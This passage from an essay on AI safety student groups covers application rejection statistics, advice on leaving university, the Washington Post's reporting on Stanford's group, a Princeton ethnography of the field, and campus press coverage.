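The true average is lower than the simple calculation suggests, and hardly anyone's chances are close to average. Rejections are also evidence that a student's chances are lower. In this example, someone with three rejections has about a 4% chance at the next programme, half the original 8%. That is a reason to find out what was missing before applying a fourth time, and a strong reason not to leave university in the hope that the fourth application will succeed. It isn't a reason to give up for good, because BlueDot has accepted people on their third or fourth application after they improved. It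 has also been excited about some people it had turned down, often because they were bad at written applications.

### Applicants who underrate themselves

Field-builders reasonably reply that some very capable people never apply because they wrongly believe they aren't good enough, and that realistic statistics could discourage them further. In the invented example, one in eight of the strong applicants would get three rejections. They would make up only about 1.5% of everyone with three rejections, so they would struggle to tell that they were the exceptions.

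In its decision emails, Kairos has tried to nudge some applicants towards other options if their strengths seem to lie elsewhere, and to encourage others not to read too much into a rejection. This seems fairer to students than encouraging everyone. How well it works depends on how precise the emails are, because only the programme knows who narrowly missed a place. A rejected applicant would learn much more from being told they were in the top tenth of those turned down than from hearing that competition was strong. Kairos has not published figures on what people do after receiving these emails.

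### Advice on dropping out

Most advice from people in and around the field is to find the next position before leaving. The Harvard graduate would ask friends, "Drop out to do what?" The graduate enthusiastically encouraged those who had a full-time job in AI safety to go to, but was hesitant about those who planned to study alone and look for work, since a student can keep learning and applying without a gap in their record. The graduate thought a place in a research programme such as MATS could also justify leaving. That is riskier than leaving for a job, because such programmes end after a few months, and about one in six participants in one MATS extension still had no job at the end of the year.

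Others have called this the waiting room strategy. A student who expects AGI within about six years stays at university until a useful position comes up, then leaves at once. This avoids arguments with family and the cost of moving somewhere without a job. Its proponent makes an exception for extremely resilient people who expect to find a position very quickly. A leave of absence is often better still, because the student can usually go back, though some universities limit how long it can last. But a student who sees classes as a waiting room may learn little from them.

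Commenters on *Dropping out isn't a plan* disagreed about whether a student needs a plan at all. One thought that leaving might be someone's first chance to focus fully on what they wanted to do, and that insisting on a plan removes most of the benefit. Another supported people leaving for an alignment organization that wanted them. This commenter also supported programmers leaving their jobs to learn about AI safety, because programmers have an unusually good safety net, but was more doubtful about students who were not yet employable and showed few signs of soon becoming exceptional. The argument for leaving without a plan is strongest for students with savings or supportive parents, who can afford to spend a year finding out what they want to do.

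80,000 Hours has also changed its general career advice to account for fast progress in AI. In an interview that Qureshi summarized for the organization in 2026, its cofounder Benjamin Todd argued that AI might automate AI research within a few years, and that this should greatly change how people think about their careers. But he sketched three timelines and said almost anyone can help in some way, even without a technical background. A student planning for several timelines would usually choose something useful in all of them, such as a part-time project that could lead to a job offer before graduation.

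## Outside observers: journalism and academic study

Most people who have written about pressure in student groups belonged to one, and outsiders have written much less. The best-known outside account is a July 2023 Washington Post investigation by Nitasha Tiku, which the Anchorage Daily News reprinted.

### The Washington Post at Stanford

Tiku's main example was Stanford. The article quotes Gabriel Mukobi, who helped start the AI safety group there, and Paul Edwards and Stephen Luby, the professors behind the course on human extinction. It also quotes Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team; Shazeda Ahmed, then a researcher at Princeton; and Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy. Mukobi is the only student quoted. The article includes nobody who had left a group or decided against joining one, and nobody from a less famous university.

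Mukobi told Tiku that he at first found it hard to believe that AI could wipe out humanity. He cared mainly about animal welfare until he joined Stanford's EA club. By 2022, progress in AI had made the warnings seem prescient. That September he emailed student mailing lists about a student-led, for-credit seminar on AI safety, and offered free boba tea to anyone who came to a 30-minute introduction. The email described both a future without disease or poverty and the possibility of human extinction. It did not mention EA or longtermism.

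Leaving out EA was defensible, since Mukobi had set up the group partly for students who did not share EA's outlook. But some students would have wanted to know where the group's ideas and money came from, which could have been explained in one sentence.

Tiku also quoted Mukobi's tree plan, which said the group would "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors" to protect its reputation. This is the most revealing evidence in the article because it comes from the group's own published plan. A new club might reasonably want to avoid disputes with faculty, but these professors were the people on campus best able to tell students what was wrong with the group's arguments.

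Tiku reported that Open Philanthropy had given Luby and Edwards more than $1.5 million, which matches the grant records. Tiku also counted AI safety groups on about 20 American and European campuses, including Georgia Tech and New York University as well as Harvard and MIT, but wrote elsewhere in the article that Open Philanthropy had helped "dozens" of AI safety clubs around the country over the previous year. The two numbers are inconsistent unless the larger one includes EA groups.

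The claim that wealthy philanthropists were recruiting "an army of elite college students" is a characterization. Donors funded the groups, but students like Mukobi did the recruiting, and Mukobi seems to have believed what he told people. "Elite" fits the largest grants much better than the fellowship, which supported organizers in roughly 110 places.

The Post's headline went further and called elite schools like Stanford "fixated on the AI apocalypse". Tiku may not have written it, since journalists often don't choose their headlines. The 100 students who had completed the Stanford group's discussions made up less than 1% of the university's student body. Edwards, who helped direct the Stanford initiative that received Open Philanthropy's money, still thought climate change was a bigger threat than rogue AI.

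Edwards began helping to develop the course in 2018. He expected students to worry about surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, but soon found that some were more interested in AI that could become as smart as people and destroy humanity. If he noticed this in the first few years, paid AI safety organizers can't have caused their interest, although Stanford's EA club might have.

His main objection was that experts did not review the movement's work. He noticed that writers on its online forums revised their work in response to comments, much as academics do after peer review, and called this "a kind of alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out". He also dismissed the idea that AI could take over the computers it would need to end humanity, because he expected people to stay in the loop for another 20 or 30 years. His objection about expert review does not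 depend on that forecast.

Edwards was less dismissive of the subject as a whole. ChatGPT had convinced him that there should be room for AI safety, and he told Tiku that a postdoctoral fellow would soon teach alignment in the computer science department as "a regular Stanford class". Luby had already rearranged his lessons to help students see the risks from AI.

### Gebru's objection and Open Philanthropy's reply

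Gebru told Tiku that "the conversation is just hijacked". She and other AI ethicists argue that the movement draws attention away from current harms, such as racist algorithms that decide who gets a mortgage and AI models trained on artists' work without payment. Applied to student groups, the objection is that able students hear about a speculative problem first and may never seriously consider the current harms.

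Levine replied that algorithmic racism deserves a robust response but, like the larger risks, stems from AI systems not behaving as their programmers intended. He said Open Philanthropy had concentrated on the theoretical risks because few others did. In a longer reply in the comments under Lizka's *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, an Open Philanthropy employee compared the two kinds of harm to present-day storms and future sea-level rise, and argued that worrying about one does not distract from the other.

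This answers Gebru's mortgage example better than her example about artists. A lender may not have intended its algorithm to discriminate, but a company that trains a model on artists' work without paying them does so deliberately. Students also have only one career each, so two causes that support each other in policy can still compete for the same graduate.

Tiku had written that Open Philanthropy put nearly half a billion dollars into developing a pipeline of talent. The employee accepted this as a fair total for eight years of spending on AI, if some EA work counts as partly about AI, but said that less than 5% went to student-oriented activities such as groups and courses. That is under $25 million, or at most about $3 million a year on average.

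Tiku also reported that groups could receive up to $100,000 a year for expenses. The employee said nearly all had much smaller budgets, and gave one American group's budget of about $7,500 as typical: $2,800 for food, $1,500 for books, $200 for digital services and $3,000 for a retreat. The October 2024 grant for the Harvard and MIT groups averaged $585,000 per group, 78 times as much. Tiku's maximum and the employee's example are equally misleading because budgets differ so much between ordinary groups and the richest ones.

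Other readers in the same discussion disagreed about the article's tone. One found nothing egregiously unfair in it and thought it fairly supportive. Another placed it about 40% of the way from unsupportive to supportive, and objected to words like "enthralled" and to the space it gave to an old racist message by Nick Bostrom, the author of *Superintelligence*. Mukobi's group stopped giving away the book after the message became public. None of these readers disputed what Tiku reported about Mukobi's emails or his plan.

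### Ahmed's study of how the community decides what it knows

Ahmed and four Princeton colleagues studied the movement in "Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety", published in 2024. An epistemic culture is a community's way of deciding what counts as knowledge. Princeton CITP lists the four colleagues as Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang.

Ahmed explained the study's origins in an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. As a graduate student at Berkeley, Ahmed had often met people worried about advanced AI and thought of them as a close-knit group on the margins. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, later convicted of fraud, began giving them large sums through his FTX Future Fund, and the researchers wanted to see what effect the money would have.

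*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) is a self-described ethnography based on observing forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. The researchers analysed four activities: building a community through career advice and online forums, forecasting AI, writing safety research, and running prize competitions. They argue that building the community and producing knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a newcomer might read a forum, enter a prize contest and post some research there. If established members like it, the newcomer may get a grant or a job and later help decide whose research is good, so the community can come to agree with itself even if everyone is honest.

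The paper opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a student organization, reads *Superintelligence* and takes a job building language models at a technology company. The student then realizes that the community behind these choices is also shaping how governments and the press think about AI. This example is only an illustration, and student groups were not one of the four activities, so the study is better evidence about the community students join than about how a club recruits them.

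Ahmed said in *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink that the people attracted to the field had mostly studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics, and that they tended to read the same few books. Ahmed described most of the interviewees as very earnest. Many did not call themselves effective altruists, and they seemed to want most of all a community where they could discuss these ideas and be taken seriously.

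Ahmed was more critical of the career advice. 80,000 Hours recommends problems that are important, tractable and neglected, and its job board sent people to OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft as well as to the British government. Ahmed argued that so much money was now going into AI safety that it was no longer neglected. That may be true of money and attention, but 80,000 Hours thinks workers are still scarce. Ahmed also wanted interviewers to ask the field's leaders what would be lost if they were wrong, including the careers of people who had followed them. The answer matters to students who leave university to work on AI safety.

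Another complaint was about disclosure. Ahmed told Hendrix that the researchers had seen forum users advise one another not to mention a project's connection to EA. Some computer science professors had also accepted FTX money to take a semester off teaching, and thought of it as an ordinary grant. Undergraduates offered a free dinner are unlikely to look into a funder's aims if professors didn't.

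Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue in which the study appeared, went further in the same interview. He said wealthy believers had created a "funnel" that pulls scientists and policy people into one ideology and obscures other paths. Like Kairos's count of career changes, this claim needs evidence of what people would have done otherwise, which nobody has collected.

The study also has weaknesses. Metcalf and his co-editor, Jenna Burrell, said that many papers in the issue had struggled to get published elsewhere, often because reviewers found them too negative or too general about people. The editors deliberately set up a supportive process in which contributors reviewed one another's papers. This may have allowed the publication of good work that computer scientists did not want to read, but it also resembles the friendly reviewing that Edwards criticized on the forums.

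The study is also not independent of the Post's article. The article quotes Ahmed, who told Overthink that the Post's reporting was "partially inspired by our work". Where the two agree, they are therefore weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

Few people in AI safety seem to have replied to the study in detail. One reader complained that its introduction never made the main finding clear. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* takes the study more seriously and accepts that a community that relies so heavily on trust and reputation risks becoming a monoculture. It proposes requiring researchers to publish their materials so that outsiders can check and challenge their claims.

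### Universities and the parallel route

Transformer's article on the insularity of AI safety, from around the end of 2025, describes how young researchers can now train, find funding and publish online without a university. This suits people who expect powerful AI soon, because even a fast conference takes about three months to publish a paper. But researchers who work this way don't get the criticism they would get at a university.

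Specialists in language processing complained to Transformer that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, ignored the usual academic conferences and kept reinventing existing methods. A student could spend a term on a result that a professor at the same university already knew. The Stanford plan to avoid unsympathetic professors would have made this more likely, whereas Georgia Tech's group later asked faculty to be mentors.

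Insularity also affects who gets hired. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently chosen people for a new team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take someone he already knows than to vet "a random person from the internet". An MIT student who has met researchers at a retreat has that advantage, which could help keep the field concentrated even if nobody involved cares about famous universities.

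Academics have meanwhile become more interested in AI safety. Naomi Saphra, the Harvard researcher who compared the field's recruiting to a religion's, also called safety research a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments and said they had no shortage of students. Saphra and a co-author wrote in 2024 that student demand, funders looking for people to fund, and free pizza were drawing academics into interpretability.

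Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving. It nevertheless criticized the field for depending on a small circle of connected donors that includes Coefficient Giving.

### Campus newspapers

The first campus coverage was friendly. In March 2023, The Harvard Crimson reported that Harvard's AI safety team had grown to 35 Harvard and MIT students, with about 50 others in its introductory fellowship. The article quoted three members and no critics, and mentioned neither the group's funding nor its interest in members' careers. The founder's announcement had been open about the career aims. Membership had become ordinary enough that Harvard Magazine's *Strategic Planning* (2024), a profile of a student chess player, mentioned it in passing.

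A student survey from the same year suggests that concern about AI had spread far beyond the club. *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and Jurković, 2024) found that 40% of students thought the risk of extinction from AI should be as high a global priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Half worried that AI would increase economic inequality, so many students evidently took both kinds of harm seriously. The survey was not fully independent, because Jurković belonged to the AI Safety Student Team. But the team has only about 95 members, and 40% of Harvard's undergraduates would be well over 2,000 people, so most of them can't have been members, though some may have heard the argument from a friend who was.

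Recent student journalism covers AI companies and national politics more than student clubs. In The Stanford Daily's *Ache of Home* (2026), a columnist objected to the assumption that everyone at Stanford should use AI, but denied that chatbots mark the end of mankind. The Daily Bruin's *UCLA's AI company ties come with responsibility. Researchers must reckon with that* (2026) criticized the university's links with AI companies and argued that if AI ends the world, human greed will be to blame.

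The most hostile article came from the Stanford Review, a conservative student paper. In *INVESTIGATION*, Wang (2026) alleged that effective altruists in Silicon Valley had planned a campaign to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown of AI. This is close to the Post's picture of wealthy donors promoting an idea, but Wang's opening summary describes a network of political action committees, philanthropies, research nonprofits and advocacy groups, and does not mention student clubs.

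Professors now have a much larger role in press coverage. *Professor Rob Reich to serve on Newsom's AI advisory group* (Pinney, 2026) reported that the Stanford political scientist would help guide California's new AI safety framework. A month later, Reich appeared on campus with Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic in September over the dangers of superintelligence, according to *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026). *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), published by Harvard's own news service, described a Harvard Kennedy School study of how AI could cause a catastrophe.

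A Stanford or Harvard student can now hear similar warnings from a professor without joining a club, which changes the 2023 picture of students learning about AI risk in their own separate circles. But professors can have interests too. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reported that the physicist Christopher Stubbs had joined the body that can appoint most of Anthropic's board. As an adviser to Harvard's largest faculty, he had helped secure access to AI models, including Anthropic's.

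None of these articles reports organized opposition to an AI safety group by students or faculty, and no newspaper appears to have repeated Tiku's investigation of how the groups recruit. Their methods have not changed much. VAISI, at the University of Virginia, still begins with a free dinner and promises "clear pathways" to mentors and careers. The lack of controversy could mean that students don't mind the methods, or that reporters now find the companies more interesting.

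### What outsiders and insiders could see

Outsiders and former organizers both describe a close community with a short reading list, generous hospitality and a strong pull towards particular careers. Ahmed's interviewees, who liked the community more than the doctrine, resemble the lonely newcomer in Hawking's essay. Even the funder's survey in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* supports part of Tiku's account. University groups came first in that survey, so donors were right to think that campuses were a good place to find people.

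The critics differ most over what the recruiting displaced. Hawking and Banerjee worried that groups were losing sceptics and teaching poor reasoning, which would make AI safety itself worse. Gebru and Metcalf worried that recruiting drew students away from other problems they might have worked on, which could happen even if a group followed all of Hawking's advice.

Outsiders were better placed to ask about money and to interview professors whom the groups had avoided. Tiku also put Gebru's criticism to Open Philanthropy and got an answer. But neither Tiku nor Ahmed described what happened when a student raised an objection in a discussion, or whom an organizer followed up with. Banerjee could describe both because he had led the discussions. Reports of students leaving university have likewise come mainly from students and programme staff.

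Journalists and academics heard little from students who attended only once, and they wrote mostly about famous universities. A reporter who spent a term with groups at both Stanford and a large public university would learn things that former group presidents and visiting ethnographers have not been able to report.
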